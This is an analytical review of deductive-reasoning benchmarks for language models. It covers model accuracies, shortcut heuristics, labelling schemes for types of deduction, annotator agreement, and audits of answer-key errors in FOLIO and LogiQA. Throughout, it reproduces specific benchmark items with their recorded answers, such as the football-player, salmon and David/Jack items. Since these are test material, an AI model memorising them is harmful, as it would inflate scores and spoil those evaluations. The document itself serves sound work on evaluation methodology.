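Chen and colleagues report in the current version of their paper that an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 answered 88.8% of the 1,050 test items correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82.0% and GPT-4o 65.6%. DeepSeek R1 scored 80.9% on 350 of the items, and OpenAI's o1 scored 72.9% on only 70. The ranking depends partly on the sample, since R1 scored higher than Gemini on the 70 items that every model answered.

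Larger proofs are harder. R1 scored 90% at proof sizes 1 to 3, 68% at sizes 6 and 7, and 65% on a special set with sizes 8 to 11. GPT-4o scored 77%, 57% and 53% on the same three groups. GPT-5.5 did better, scoring 84% at sizes 6 and 7.

Accuracy also varied with argument form. Among items of equal proof size, accuracy averaged over the models was 10.4 points lower for those containing a reductio ad absurdum, 8.0 points lower for those containing modus tollens, and 5.7 points higher for those containing modus ponens. The two harder forms reject an assumption because of what would follow from it, while modus ponens draws a conclusion directly from its premises.

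Chen and colleagues also tested whether prior knowledge helps by giving GPT-4 the statements without the premises. It scored 33.7% on JustLogic and 40.0% on FOLIO, where chance is 33.3% for both, and 52.1% on LogiQA 2.0, where chance is 25%. In other runs on JustLogic, Llama3-70B scored 39.0%, and GPT-4's gap from chance grew to 2.7 points without the instruction to expect equal numbers of each answer. World knowledge therefore gives little, if any, help on JustLogic. The wording of the statements helps more, since a simple classifier trained on them without the premises scored 63.2%.

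### A test that varies one thing at a time

A JustLogic item with a larger proof usually has more text as well as more steps, so a falling score does not show which of the two causes the difficulty. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026), Islam, Ameen and Hamid tried to separate such causes. They tested seven ordinary instruction-tuned models and nine reasoning models, all open-weight.

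Every prompt contained a chain of rules between meaningless words: if X0 then X1, if X1 then X2, and so on. Given that X0 holds, the model had to label the last item in the chain true, false or indeterminate. One set varied only the length of the chain, doubling it repeatedly from one step to 128. Another kept the chain at four steps and added between one and 128 irrelevant rules. A third used a five-step chain, added irrelevant rules, and included a premise that contradicted the chain partway along. Each condition had 20 prompts.

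| Condition | Recorded answer | Instruction-tuned models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 128 steps | True | 100% | 70–100% |
| Most irrelevant rules tested (usually 128) | True | 80–100% | 65–100% |
| Contradictory premises | Indeterminate | 0–0.3% | 7.5–72.5% |

Islam and colleagues conclude that contradictions are much harder for these models than long chains, but they acknowledge that the models may simply tend to answer "true". The recorded answer was "true" for every item in the first two sets and for none in the third, so a program that always prints "true" would score 100%, 100% and 0%. The instruction-tuned models scored very close to this. The scores therefore cannot show that these models followed 128 steps. Removing a link from half of the chains would have tested whether they did.

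Another problem with the third set is that "true" is a defensible answer in standard logic when premises conflict, and the prompt did not tell models to answer "indeterminate" in that case. Most models were also tested with only one irrelevant rule in this set, because testing stopped once a model scored below 95%. None of the 16 models was a leading commercial one, so the results don't cover the strongest systems.

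### Writing compared with generating

Labels are most reliable when a program writes both the logic and the English. Chen and colleagues rechecked all 7,000 JustLogic items with truth tables and found that the recorded label was right for 99.6% of them. With FOLIO and LogicBench, a person has to judge whether the English matches the logic, and people miss some mismatches. A builder can still recheck a FOLIO label against its formulas, which is impossible with an ordinary examination question.

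Programs also give better control of difficulty. A builder who wants a thousand RuleTaker questions of depth five can generate them. FOLIO's depths depended on the stories people wrote and the templates they received. Its most common depth is four, and 28.7% of the items need five or more steps.

FOLIO's language is more natural than JustLogic's. JustLogic's arguments can jump between unrelated subjects, such as glaciers and violins, and it expresses simple negation with sentences like "It is a common misconception that every soul is a candidate for immortality". JustLogic has a larger vocabulary, with 10,557 different words against FOLIO's 4,351, and a standard readability formula rates it as harder to read. But that formula measures the length of words and sentences, which doesn't show whether the language is natural.

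FOLIO's inferences are also more varied, because its formulas can express "all" and "some" and its proofs mix many forms. RuleTaker mostly repeats modus ponens, LogicBench covers many patterns but only one step at a time, and JustLogic is limited to propositional logic. Generators can be extended, though. Chen and colleagues added premises containing "and", worded in 12 ways, and accuracy changed by only about one point on average.

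Writing and generating questions differ most in the labor they require. A new FOLIO conclusion takes a trained person about 40 minutes, while a generator can replace a whole test set whenever its answers leak. A builder who needs a steady supply of questions of known difficulty will therefore have to generate most of them. A smaller set like FOLIO is still useful for testing whether a model can deduce from prose that a person might write.

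### Can a model learn the templates instead of the logic?

A question generator uses a limited set of patterns, which a model might learn without learning to deduce. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) trained small models from scratch on chains of implications, some with a missing link. Models trained only on the final answers tended to memorise examples or exploit biases in the data, while models also trained on the worked steps learned to follow the chain.

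Results on FOLIO hint at the same problem. After training on FOLIO, RoBERTa scored 63.5% on the stories built from syllogism templates and 60.7% on those written from scratch. GPT-4, given only eight solved examples, scored 53.1% on the template stories and 75.4% on the others. Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned some of the templates' logical patterns.

JustLogic has a more obvious weakness. The sentence in a "true" or "false" question always occurs in the premises, sometimes in negated form, while the sentence in an "uncertain" question does not. A rule that uses this difference and the wording of the question scores 79.6% without any deduction, higher than seven of the ten models tested. GPT-5.5 scored 83.2% on the items that the rule gets wrong, so its result cannot depend mainly on that rule.

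Builders can vary both the wording and the logical form of their questions. Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Logic*, expressed each of their logical templates in 11 subject areas and with meaningless strings of letters. The premises of one geography item are that land that has been uplifted or heavily eroded will have tall, steep mountains, and that a certain area has none. It follows that the area has not been heavily eroded, and the answer is the same when nonsense replaces the sentences. A model that had mastered the logic should do equally well on every version. In 2024, stronger models tended to do better with the nonsense strings, while smaller ones relied more on the real-world context.

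Varying the proof depth also helps. RoBERTa, trained only on questions up to depth three, scored 97.6% on RuleTaker questions of depth five. Memorising proofs of a fixed length would not easily explain that score.

But this defence covers only the features a builder thinks to vary. New JustLogic items from the same program would have the same weakness in their "uncertain" questions, and Chen and colleagues accept that a model could be tuned to their public generator. A builder can reduce that risk by keeping some argument forms and wordings private and scoring them separately.

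## Labelling which kinds of deduction the questions cover

A program that generates questions can record the form of each argument while building it. Examination questions come with an answer but no description of the reasoning, so benchmark builders must add one to show which kinds of deduction the test covers or to break a score down by kind.

### LogiQA's five types

Liu and colleagues took five types of deduction from Patrick Hurley's textbook *A Concise Introduction to Logic* and sorted LogiQA's test questions into them by hand.

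| Type | Definition, in outline | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical | Decides whether something belongs to a category, usually with "all", "no" or "some" | 30.8% |
| Sufficient conditional | Uses statements of the form "If P, then Q" | 27.6% |
| Necessary conditional | Uses statements such as "P only if Q" or "Q whenever P" | 24.7% |
| Disjunctive | Has "either … or …" premises; the conclusion holds as long as one premise holds | 18.5% |
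| Conjunctive | Has "both … and …" premises; the conclusion holds only if all the premises hold | 21.3% |

The shares add up to 122.9% because one question can have several types, with an average of about 1.2 per question. Adding the two conditional shares therefore doesn't give the share of questions that involve a conditional, which could be anywhere from 27.6% to 52.3%, depending on how many questions have both labels.

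Liu and colleagues illustrate categorical reasoning with an example about acquaintances. Everyone who knows Jack has a master's degree, and everyone who knows Ms Lin is from Shanghai. David knows Jack, and Ms Lin is David's friend. So David belongs to both categories, if the solver assumes that people know their friends.

### One conditional under two names

"If P, then Q" and "P only if Q" have the same logical form. Each is false only when P is true and Q is false. "If Charlie is a dog, he is a mammal" and "Charlie is a dog only if he is a mammal" are therefore true in the same circumstances. Every conditional has a sufficient condition on one side and a necessary condition on the other, so these two types differ only in wording.

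Another LogiQA item shows this in symbols. Its three conditional premises are that salmon swim in Flower Bay only if the trees on the shore have lost their leaves, that salmon cannot swim there if there is a dam downstream, and that the salmon are migrating if many sea eagles and brown bears gather. There are now many salmon in the bay, so the trees have lost their leaves. Liu and colleagues call the premise about leaves a necessary condition and the other two sufficient conditions, but they write all three with the same arrow.

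Even the wording does not clearly separate the types. The definition of a necessary conditional includes "Q whenever P", which in ordinary English means "if P, then Q", so two careful annotators could put the same sentence under different types.

There is still some reason to record the wording, because people often misread "only if" as "if", which reverses the conditional, and a model might do the same. A benchmark builder could test for this with pairs of questions that are identical apart from the phrase. LogiQA's two groups of conditional questions don't provide such a test because they also differ in subject and difficulty.

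Each conditional type also mixes several kinds of inference. In the example given for the sufficient type, Hank says he will go climbing if it doesn't rain. It drizzles, so Jimmy assumes Hank will stay at home, and accuses him of breaking his word when he goes climbing anyway. The best answer is that Jimmy's reasoning is illogical, because he has denied the antecedent. The solver has to recognise a fallacy here, whereas the salmon item requires a valid inference.

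The printed example of the necessary type is missing a premise. According to its passage, a nation can bring its education to a new stage only if the government reinforces basic education, and it needs a strong educational enterprise to stand out among nations. The natural answer is that the nation should reinforce basic education to stand out. This follows only if a strong educational enterprise requires education to reach the new stage, which the passage never states.

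### "Either … or" and "both … and"

The definition of disjunctive reasoning mistakenly describes proof by cases, where a conclusion holds as long as one of two alternatives does. For example, if rain would cancel the match, snow would cancel it too, and it will either rain or snow, then there will be no match.

LogiQA's own example, the item about whether Mark drove, instead requires a disjunctive syllogism, because the solver has to rule out the visit to his teacher. The definition requires the conclusion to hold under both alternatives, but if Mark had visited his teacher, he might well have driven. An annotator who followed the definition literally would therefore reject this example, while one who looked for the words "either … or" would accept it.

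The definition of conjunctive reasoning is too broad, because nearly every argument, including modus ponens, needs its premises together. Read literally, the definition also doesn't fit many valid arguments, since a conclusion can be true when a premise is false. For example, "All fish are mammals, whales are fish, so whales are mammals" is valid and has a true conclusion, but both premises are false.

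### The football item, step by step

Liu and colleagues illustrate conjunctive reasoning with the item about six football players, in which U and Z are on the field. A full derivation takes five steps.

| Step | Premises used | Conclusion | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V is off only if U is off; U is on | V is on | Modus tollens |
| 2 | V and X are not both on; V is on | X is off | "Not both" |
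| 3 | If W is on, X is on; X is off | W is off | Modus tollens |
| 4 | If Y and Z are both on, W is on; W is off | Y and Z are not both on | Modus tollens |
| 5 | Y and Z are not both on; Z is on | Y is off | "Not both" |

Three of the five steps are modus tollens. The other two start from a denied conjunction (two things are not both true) and infer from the truth of one that the other is false. The "conjunctive" label therefore has some basis, but a model that handled "and" perfectly and could not use modus tollens would fail at the first step.

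The item's wording could fit four of the five types. It has an "only if" rule, two "if" rules and several uses of "and", and its first rule, that exactly one of V and X is on the field, amounts to an "either … or". The item may have several labels, since the paper uses it only to illustrate one type. In a table of scores by type, though, a wrong answer to it would lower the conjunctive score even if the model's mistake was on a conditional.

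### How annotators assigned the types

Five workers shared the labelling for the second version of the dataset (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *LogiQA2.0*). Each worker received a written description of one type of deduction and decided whether it applied to each question. A question's labels are the types that the workers decided applied to it.

This arrangement is quick because each person has to learn only one definition. But no two people judged the same type on the same question, so agreement between them can't be measured. If one worker applied a definition too broadly, the dataset would overcount that type, and no one could tell from the records.

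There are signs that this happened. Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, displays 100 of the training questions with their labels. Of these, 92 have the sufficient conditional label, 89 conjunctive, 58 categorical, 36 necessary conditional and 29 disjunctive. That averages about three labels per question, compared with 1.2 in the first version. The sample is small and comes from a different set of questions, which could account for some of the increase. Even so, 84 of the 100 have both the sufficient conditional and the conjunctive label, so those two labels barely distinguish one question from another.

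Some of the labels are hard to defend. One question asks for the best summary of a passage about NASA's budget and has all five labels. Another asks what the word "will" means in a sentence and is labelled categorical and conjunctive. A third has the single premise that Li Lin is a civil servant but not a college graduate, from which it follows that not all civil servants are college graduates. This is a clear case of categorical reasoning, but the question's only label is sufficient conditional.

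The flawed item about peace in Asia and Africa lacks the necessary conditional label, although one of its premises is that world peace can be guaranteed *only when* terrorism is eradicated. The question about Arab poets and Homer, which asks what would support an argument, has three deductive labels even though its answer does not follow from the passage. The only way for the five workers to mark a question as not deductive was for all of them to say no.

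A second worker for each type would have made it possible to calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when a label is this common. Two workers who each applied "conjunctive" to 89% of questions at random would agree on about 80% of them, but their kappa would be close to zero.

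The number of labelled questions in the first version is uncertain. The 2020 paper implies that it was 867, while the later paper on LogiQA 2.0 gives 651. The published shares fit 867 better. One of them is 30.8%, which matches 267 of 867 questions. No whole number of questions out of 651 rounds to that share, since 200 gives 30.7% and 201 gives 30.9%. The 2020 paper also counts its test questions by length, and those counts add up to 876, much closer to 867 than to 651. If 867 is right, the published shares may not describe the 651 questions that people now use.

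### RoBERTa's accuracy by type

In 2020, Liu and colleagues used the labels to break down the results of RoBERTa, their best model, after training it on LogiQA. It scored 55.00% on categorical questions, 17.11% on sufficient conditionals, 19.29% on necessary conditionals, 22.67% on disjunctive questions and 21.98% on conjunctive ones. Only the categorical score was above chance, which is 25%. These results are dated, but they show how much a model's accuracy can vary with the type of deduction.

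RoBERTa did much better on the categorical questions, but not necessarily because their logic is easier. Some of them, such as the one about children's products, give a definition and ask which case fits it, and a model can sometimes answer those from knowledge of the words.

RoBERTa's 17% on sufficient conditional questions is low enough to suggest that it tended to choose certain wrong options. About 239 questions had this label if the total was 867, and random guessing would score below 20% on that many questions only about one time in thirty. Liu and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's mistake on the salmon item to ignoring the word "not" in the condition about the dam. Without that word, the presence of salmon would seem to show that there is a dam, which is one of the wrong options.

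The smaller differences show little. The 2.2-point gap between the two conditional scores could easily be due to chance in groups of this size, and the two types have the same logical form anyway. The profile also can't show which inference failed. A low conditional score could come from trouble with modus tollens, negation, spotting fallacies or long chains, since the label covers all of them.

The arithmetic also has a problem. Multiplying each type's share of the questions by RoBERTa's accuracy on that type and adding the results gives 35.3%, the same as its accuracy on the whole test. The two figures should match if every question has exactly one type, but many have two or more, and a correct answer to one of those should count more than once and raise the total. Either RoBERTa got all of those questions wrong, which is very unlikely even with random guessing, or some questions had no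 type, or the shares and accuracies come from different sets of labels. Benchmark builders can avoid this uncertainty by printing the number of questions beside each accuracy.

### ReClor's 17 question types

LogiQA's types describe the premises, whereas Yu and colleagues classified ReClor's 1,000 test questions by what the reader has to do. They adapted their type descriptions from Khan Academy and gave each question one type, so the shares add up to 100%. Their list does not separate deductive questions from others, but the descriptions allow a rough division.

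| Relation to deduction | Question types and shares | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly deductive | Implication 4.6%, sufficient assumption 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Arguable | Flaw 11.7%, necessary assumption 11.4%, principle 6.5%, most strongly supported 5.6%, matching flaws 3.1%, matching structure 3.0% | 41.3% |
| Evidence and explanation | Weaken 11.3%, strengthen 9.4%, explain or resolve 8.4%, evaluation 1.3% | 30.4% |
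| Describing an argument | Main point 3.6%, technique 3.6%, role 3.2%, dispute 3.0% | 13.4% |
| Unclassified | Others 7.3% | 7.3% |

An implication question asks what follows from the premises. In one, a psychologist claims that nobody can learn to read an alphabetic language without learning how letters represent sounds, yet many children taught by the "whole-language" method learn to read. It follows that the method does not prevent some children from learning how letters represent sounds. One distractor is that the method itself teaches them this, which does not follow because they might have learned it elsewhere.

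A sufficient assumption question instead asks for a premise that would make the argument valid. To check an option, the solver adds it to the passage and sees whether the conclusion must then be true.

Among the arguable types, necessary assumptions, such as the one in the North Tarrytown question, are the best candidates to count as deductive. Counting them would raise the deductive share from 7.6% to 19.0%. However, if a passage's argument is only meant to make its conclusion likely, what it "requires" is partly a matter of judgement.

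Flaw questions are more mixed. The one about the purpose of laws needs formal logic, because the flaw is denying the antecedent. Its distractors name other flaws, such as inferring a cause from a correlation, and a question with one of those as its right answer would test knowledge of evidence instead. Principle questions are also mixed, since applying a stated rule to a case can be deduction, but finding a rule that would justify a decision usually isn't. Questions that ask which option is "most strongly supported" set a lower standard than entailment, though the right option may still be entailed.

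The deductive share of ReClor therefore lies between 7.6% and 48.9%, leaving aside the unclassified questions. Narrowing that range would require reading each of the roughly 400 questions in the arguable group.

A benchmark could label each question with both Yu and colleagues' types and Hurley's types. The psychologist's question, for example, is an implication question under Yu and colleagues' types, and its premises contain a necessary condition and the word "many". Using both sets of labels could show whether a model has trouble with necessary conditions in general or only when it has to supply one as a missing premise.

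### LogiEval's four broad types

Liu and colleagues divided LogiEval's 6,235 questions into 3,681 deductive, 1,214 inductive, 961 abductive and 379 analogical ones. Analogical reasoning applies the relation between one pair of things to another pair. Unlike LogiQA's categories, these separate deduction from other kinds of reasoning. About 59% of the questions are classed as deductive, but the label doesn't show which inferences they need.

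A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, first proposed a type for each question. Three people then reviewed the proposal independently, and the majority decided the label. This takes less work than labelling from scratch, and three judgements per question are better than the one in LogiQA 2.0. The risk is that reviewers tend to accept plausible suggestions. A benchmark builder could measure this effect by having people label a few hundred questions without seeing the model's proposals and comparing the results.

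Liu and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (a version of the same statistic for three or more annotators) of 0.72, which they describe as substantial agreement. But in the printed instructions, annotators are asked only whether a conclusion is valid, invalid or uncertain, with no mention of the four types. The kappa therefore seems to measure agreement about answers, and the three annotators might still disagree about whether a question is inductive or abductive, which is often hard to tell.

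One of the two examples in those instructions could also mislead. It labels the argument from "All birds fly" to "Penguins fly" as invalid. The label is correct because the argument has no premise that penguins are birds. But many people would assume that premise without noticing, and could then take the example to mean that an argument is invalid whenever its conclusion is false.

Liu and colleagues also used Qwen3-30B-A3B's failures to select a harder subset of the benchmark. If the model misinterpreted a question, it could propose the wrong type, and the question could also end up in the hard subset. The accuracy of that subset's breakdown by type therefore depends on whether the human reviewers caught such errors.

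### What a fuller coverage table would list

None of these schemes records enough to explain why a model gets a deductive question wrong. LogicBench's division by inference rule comes closest, but its questions need only one rule each. A fuller scheme would label each question with its quantifiers, its negations, the inference rules in its proof, the depth of that proof, and whether the solver has to find a conclusion, a missing premise or a flaw.

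Five LogiQA items would look like this:

| Item | Inference rules | Quantifiers | Negation needed | Depth | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football players | Modus tollens, "not both" | None | Yes | 5 | Find the conclusion |
| Salmon | Modus ponens | None | No | 1 | Find the conclusion |
| Li Lin | One case disproves "all" | "Not all" | Yes | 1 | Find the conclusion |
| Hank and the drizzle | Denying the antecedent (fallacy) | None | Yes | 1 | Find the flaw |
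| Dormitory | Categorical syllogism | "No", "some" | Yes | 1 | Find the missing premise |

In the dormitory item, no employee who lives in area A is a textile worker, and the argument concludes that some employees in workshop B do not live in area A. The missing premise is that some textile workers work in workshop B. The proof takes one step, but the solver has to work back from the conclusion to find the premise, and a model that is good at drawing conclusions may not be as good at finding missing premises. LogiQA's five types do not distinguish between these two skills.

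Filling in such a table requires a written proof of each answer. The program that generates questions can also write their proofs, but examination questions need a person trained in logic. FOLIO's 40 minutes per conclusion gives a rough idea of how long this takes.

The builder also has to publish the list of permitted inference rules, because depth depends on it. The football item, for example, would have a depth of four if the rules let a solver go straight from "W is off" and "Z is on" to "Y is off". The table also needs a convention for which proof to use when a question has several, such as RuleTaker's choice of the shallowest. Two people should then fill in the table independently for a sample of questions, and the builder should calculate a separate kappa for each column.

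More detailed labels also leave fewer questions under each label. To measure accuracy to within about ten points either way, a builder may need nearly 100 questions of each kind. If 651 questions were divided evenly among five inference rules and three ranges of depth, each combination would have about 43, and the margin of error could be as wide as 15 points either way. It is better to choose a few comparisons in advance, such as modus ponens against modus tollens at the same depth, and find or write enough questions for those.

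## Checking that the answer key is right

Wrong answers in the key, like the one for the LogiQA 2.0 item about peace in Asia and Africa, can make a table of accuracy by inference rule show a weakness that the model doesn't have.

### How to check a key

A thorough check combines people, language models and a theorem prover, since each can miss errors that the others catch:

1. Several people or models answer every item without seeing the key.
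2. Two translators, working separately, turn the premises and the possible answers into formulas.
3. A prover computes the answer from each set of formulas.
4. Someone trained in logic reads every item on which any of these answers conflicts with the key, and a sample of the rest.
5. That reviewer keeps the recorded answer, corrects it, or marks the item as ambiguous.

Strong models make it easier to re-solve the questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from fifteen well-known benchmarks to several leading models, then inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. This method misses an error when every model gives the answer in the key, either because they all read an ambiguous question as its writer did or because they all make the mistake recorded in the key.

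For their Chinese benchmark *HyperLogic* (2026), researchers at Fudan University and Tencent had two agents, built on models from different companies, each translate the finished item into variables and constraints. Solvers then computed the answers. To find rules missing from each translation, the team checked whether the text ruled out particular situations that the translation allowed. To find invented rules, they removed one constraint at a time and checked whether the text permitted the situations that became possible. The review also covered answers that matched, because both agents can misread the text in the same way.

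When a prover is used to check the answer key, the recorded answers must not influence how problems are translated into formulas. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) retry a translation whenever the prover's result contradicts the recorded answer. That is reasonable for judging a model's reasoning steps against a trusted key, as they do. In a check of the key itself, it would hide errors, because a translator with enough attempts may produce formulas that fit a wrong answer.

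Reviewers also need more choices than "right" and "wrong". In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), five workers judged each label that a program had flagged as doubtful. The confirmed errors fell into four groups: most workers preferred the program's label, most accepted both labels, most accepted neither, or there was no majority. For a logic item, these would correspond to a wrong letter in the key, two correct options, no correct option, and wording that people read differently. Changing the key fixes a wrong letter, but the other three faults require rewriting or removing the item.

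### David, Jack and Ms. Lin

The LogiQA question about David's acquaintances could belong to any of three of these groups, depending on what the reader assumes. David knows Mr. Zhang's friend Jack, and Jack knows David's friend Ms. Lin. Among these people, everyone who knows Jack has a master's degree, and everyone who knows Ms. Lin is from Shanghai. The question is who is from Shanghai and has a master's degree. Liu and colleagues give David as the answer, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) reprints the item, with the same answer, as an example of deduction.

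A prover with only these premises could not derive any of the four options. David knows Jack, so he has a master's degree, but Ms. Lin is only his friend, and no premise connects friendship with knowing. Jack knows Ms. Lin, so he is from Shanghai, but nothing follows about his degree. The answer depends on which premises the reader adds:

| Added premises | Who must be from Shanghai with a master's degree |
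|---|---|
| None | Nobody |
| Friends know each other | David |
| People know themselves | Jack |
| Both of these | David and Jack |
| Both, and knowing is always mutual | David, Jack and Ms. Lin |

The examiner evidently had the second row in mind. But people know themselves in the ordinary sense of "know", so Jack is someone who knows Jack.

A person taking the exam can work around this problem because only one option can be right, "friends know each other" is the more natural assumption, and few people would think of Jack as one of his own acquaintances. A model that sees all four options can reason the same way. The problem is worse when a builder converts the item into entailment pairs, because each pair contains only one option. A model could defensibly label "Jack is from Shanghai and has a master's degree" as entailed, but the converted key would mark it wrong.

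Two small changes would repair the item: adding the premise that friends know each other, and writing "everyone *else* who knows Jack" and "everyone *else* who knows Ms. Lin". David is then the only answer, even if knowing is mutual.

### The 2026 audit of FOLIO

FOLIO should be easier to check than LogiQA, because every sentence already has a formula. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues reviewed FOLIO's whole validation split by hand in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (June 2026). A doctoral student and a research fellow, both with coursework in logic, each reviewed half of the entries and then checked the other's half. They disagreed on 9.1% of the entries about whether a formula was correct and on 10.2% about whether a sentence was ambiguous, and settled these cases by discussion.

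| Finding | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formulas | 117 of 275 entries | 42.5% |
| Ambiguous English | 49 of 275 entries | 17.8% |
| Wrong answer labels | 17 of 202 conclusions | 8.4% |
| Original label differs from the solver's result | Not given | 18% |

The 275 entries consist of 73 stories and 202 conclusions. A story has about six sentences but counts as one entry, so one mistranslated sentence makes the whole entry faulty. If every faulty entry had only one mistranslated sentence, fewer than one sentence in five would be wrong. The 42.5% error rate is therefore the relevant figure for someone who needs whole stories translated correctly into logic, but it overstates how often FOLIO's writers mistranslated a sentence.

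The 17 corrected labels are 8.4% of the 202 conclusions, which are the only items with labels. Brunello and colleagues describe them as 8.4% of the entire dataset, but they are 6.2% of its 275 items. If the validation split is a fair sample of FOLIO, the label error rate for the whole benchmark is probably between about 5% and 13%.

The reviewers also looked at 213 formulas from students' logic exercises, which instructors had already validated with an automatic tool, and counted none as wrong, so they do not seem to have been unusually strict.

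### Why a wrong formula may have a right label

One FOLIO story is about the members of a club. Those who often perform in school talent shows attend school events and are very engaged with them. Every member either performs often or is inactive and disinterested. The inactive, disinterested members chaperone dances, and chaperones are not students at the school. Bonnie is a member, and either she is a student at the school and also attends and is very engaged with school events, or neither is true of her. The task is to label the conclusion that Bonnie often performs in talent shows.

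If Bonnie is both engaged and a student, she is not a chaperone, so she is not inactive and must perform. If she is neither engaged nor a student, she does not perform. Both cases fit the premises, so the correct answer is "unknown", which matches the answer key.

The formulas are much worse than the label. They misspell "Student" as "Studen" and "bonnie" as "bonne", lack a bracket, and leave out part of a sentence. The conclusion uses the predicate "Perform" where the premises have "PerformOftenIn", and a prover treats the two as unrelated. A mismatch like this biases the result, because the prover can neither prove nor refute a conclusion whose property appears in none of the premises. It returns "unknown" whatever the English means, and that happens to be the correct answer for Bonnie.

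Faults like these explain most of the conflicts with the solver. Brunello and colleagues ran Z3, an automatic solver, on the original formulas, and its result differed from the recorded label for about 36 conclusions (18%). At most 17 of those can involve a wrong label, so more than half of the conflicts had some other cause. Usually this was a bad formula, though in 2% of cases the inference needed background knowledge that the story did not state. A conflict with a solver therefore does not justify changing the key without reading the item. It is unclear why the prover used by FOLIO's builders failed to detect so many faulty formulas.

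In the audit's most quoted result, Gemma 4 31B rose from 50.9% to 74.2% on the corrected data, Qwen3-30B-A3B from 47.5% to 58.5%, and GPT-4o-mini from 48.4% to 61.5%. These scores measure translation from English into logic. The model receives a text and a list of predicates, writes a formula, and is scored correct if Z3 finds the formula equivalent to the reference. The models also received a corrected list of predicates the second time, so some of the gain may come from better input rather than better reference formulas.

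*HyperLogic* attributes these gains of 11 to 23 points to "corrected labels". The phrase is easy to misread as the answers true, false and unknown, but changing 17 of 202 answers moves a question-answering score by at most 8.4 points. The 8.4% matters to someone who shows a model only the English and marks its answer, while the 42.5% matters to someone who marks formulas or uses them to recheck the answers.

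### When a sentence has two readings

Brunello and colleagues call a sentence ambiguous when a reader could defend two non-equivalent formulas that use the same predicates. "Some pets are not mammals" may mean that at least one pet is not a mammal, or that at least two are not. "An organisation is non-profit if it has a charitable mission" may mean that having such a mission is enough to qualify, or it may define the term, so that every non-profit has a charitable mission. "Either … or" may or may not allow both alternatives to be true.

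FOLIO's writers had a rule that "either … or" never allows both options to be true, but Brunello and colleagues still mark such sentences as ambiguous. A model being tested doesn't have the writers' guidelines, so the prompt has to include the rule if answers depend on it.

Whether "either … or" allows both alternatives to be true often makes no difference to the answer. The reviewers flagged Bonnie's story for this wording, but its answer is "unknown" on both readings. The reading does matter in their example "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds". If Coco is one of Peter's pets and a monkey, the statement "Coco is not a bird" follows when only one alternative can be true. If both can be true, the statement is unknown, at least for a solver that doesn't know that monkeys aren't birds.

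A builder can tell the two situations apart by running the prover once for each reading. An item can stay in the test if its label is the same each time. Otherwise, it needs to be reworded or marked for exclusion from the main score. The 17.8% includes some harmless sentences, so it is not the share of items with doubtful answers.

### Cleaning FOLIO with a prover

Ni and colleagues cleaned FOLIO in March 2026 with much less human work. They ran the Vampire theorem prover on the original formulas. When the premises were inconsistent or the result differed from the recorded label, one language-model agent diagnosed the translation error and another repaired it.

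| Outcome | Training set | Validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Prover confirmed the label | 674 (67.3%) | 154 (75.9%) |
| Confirmed after automatic repair | 23 (2.3%) | 10 (4.9%) |
| Left for manual review | 304 (30.4%) | 39 (19.2%) |
| Total | 1,001 | 203 |

The automatic repair achieved little. It settled 10 of the 49 problem items in the validation set and left the other 39 for people.

Their estimate of label errors in the validation set, 1.5%, which would be three of 203 items, is also far below the 8.4% from the June audit. The procedure probably explains much of the difference. The agents repaired each set of formulas until the prover returned the recorded label, so they could "verify" a wrong label by changing the logic to fit it. Brunello and colleagues' reviewers instead compared each label with both the English and the corrected formulas. Their 8.4% is the better estimate, though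 it still rests on two people's judgement.

Models can save labour without changing the key if they are used only to set the order in which people review entries. Brunello and colleagues had Gemma 4 label each FOLIO formula as correct, wrong or uncertain, and propose a replacement for any it did not label correct. They then simulated a perfect reviewer who checked the uncertain cases first and then those labelled wrong. The data reached 90% accuracy after this reviewer had read about 20% of the entries, compared with 76% for someone reading the original formulas in random order. The saving depends on the model rarely rejecting a correct formula, and Gemma did so only about 3% of the time. A benchmark builder would have to test that rate on a small sample before using another model or applying the method to another benchmark.

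### Error rates in other benchmarks

Three of the fifteen benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned were logic tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. All three are also in BIG-Bench Hard, a widely used subset. Vendrow and colleagues checked 200 questions from each task and found no bad questions in two tasks and nine (4.5%) in the third. Those nine were badly written, for instance contradictory or ambiguous, and none of the 600 questions simply had the wrong answer recorded. By comparison, 0.4% of JustLogic's labels were wrong.

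LogiQA and ReClor seem to have had no comparable audit, so the highest fair score on either is unknown. Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for LogiQA. They had three postgraduate students answer 500 of the test questions. The students averaged 86%, and on 25 questions (5%) all three chose a different answer from the key.

If the students' mistakes had been independent, all three would have missed the same question about 0.3% of the time (0.14 × 0.14 × 0.14), or once or twice in 500 questions, so their mistakes must have clustered on particular questions. Some of the 25 may just be hard, but they are the obvious place to start an audit.

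The workers who re-solved LogiQA 2.0 produced a similar list of items, but the team had those items retranslated, which doesn't correct any mistakes in the original answer key.

### What a wrong key does to the score

If a share *e* of the recorded answers is wrong, a perfect reasoner loses the mark on those items and scores 1 − *e*. In FOLIO's original validation labels, *e* is 8.4%, so a perfect reasoner would score 185 out of 202, or 91.6%.

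An imperfect model loses marks in the same way, but it sometimes gains one when its mistake matches the mistake in the key. If its true accuracy is *a*, there are *k* possible answers, and its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones, its expected score is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*/(*k* − 1)

With three labels and an *e* of 8.4%, a model with a true accuracy of 95% would score 87.2%, and one with 90% would score 82.9%. The measured difference between them would be about 4.4 points instead of five.

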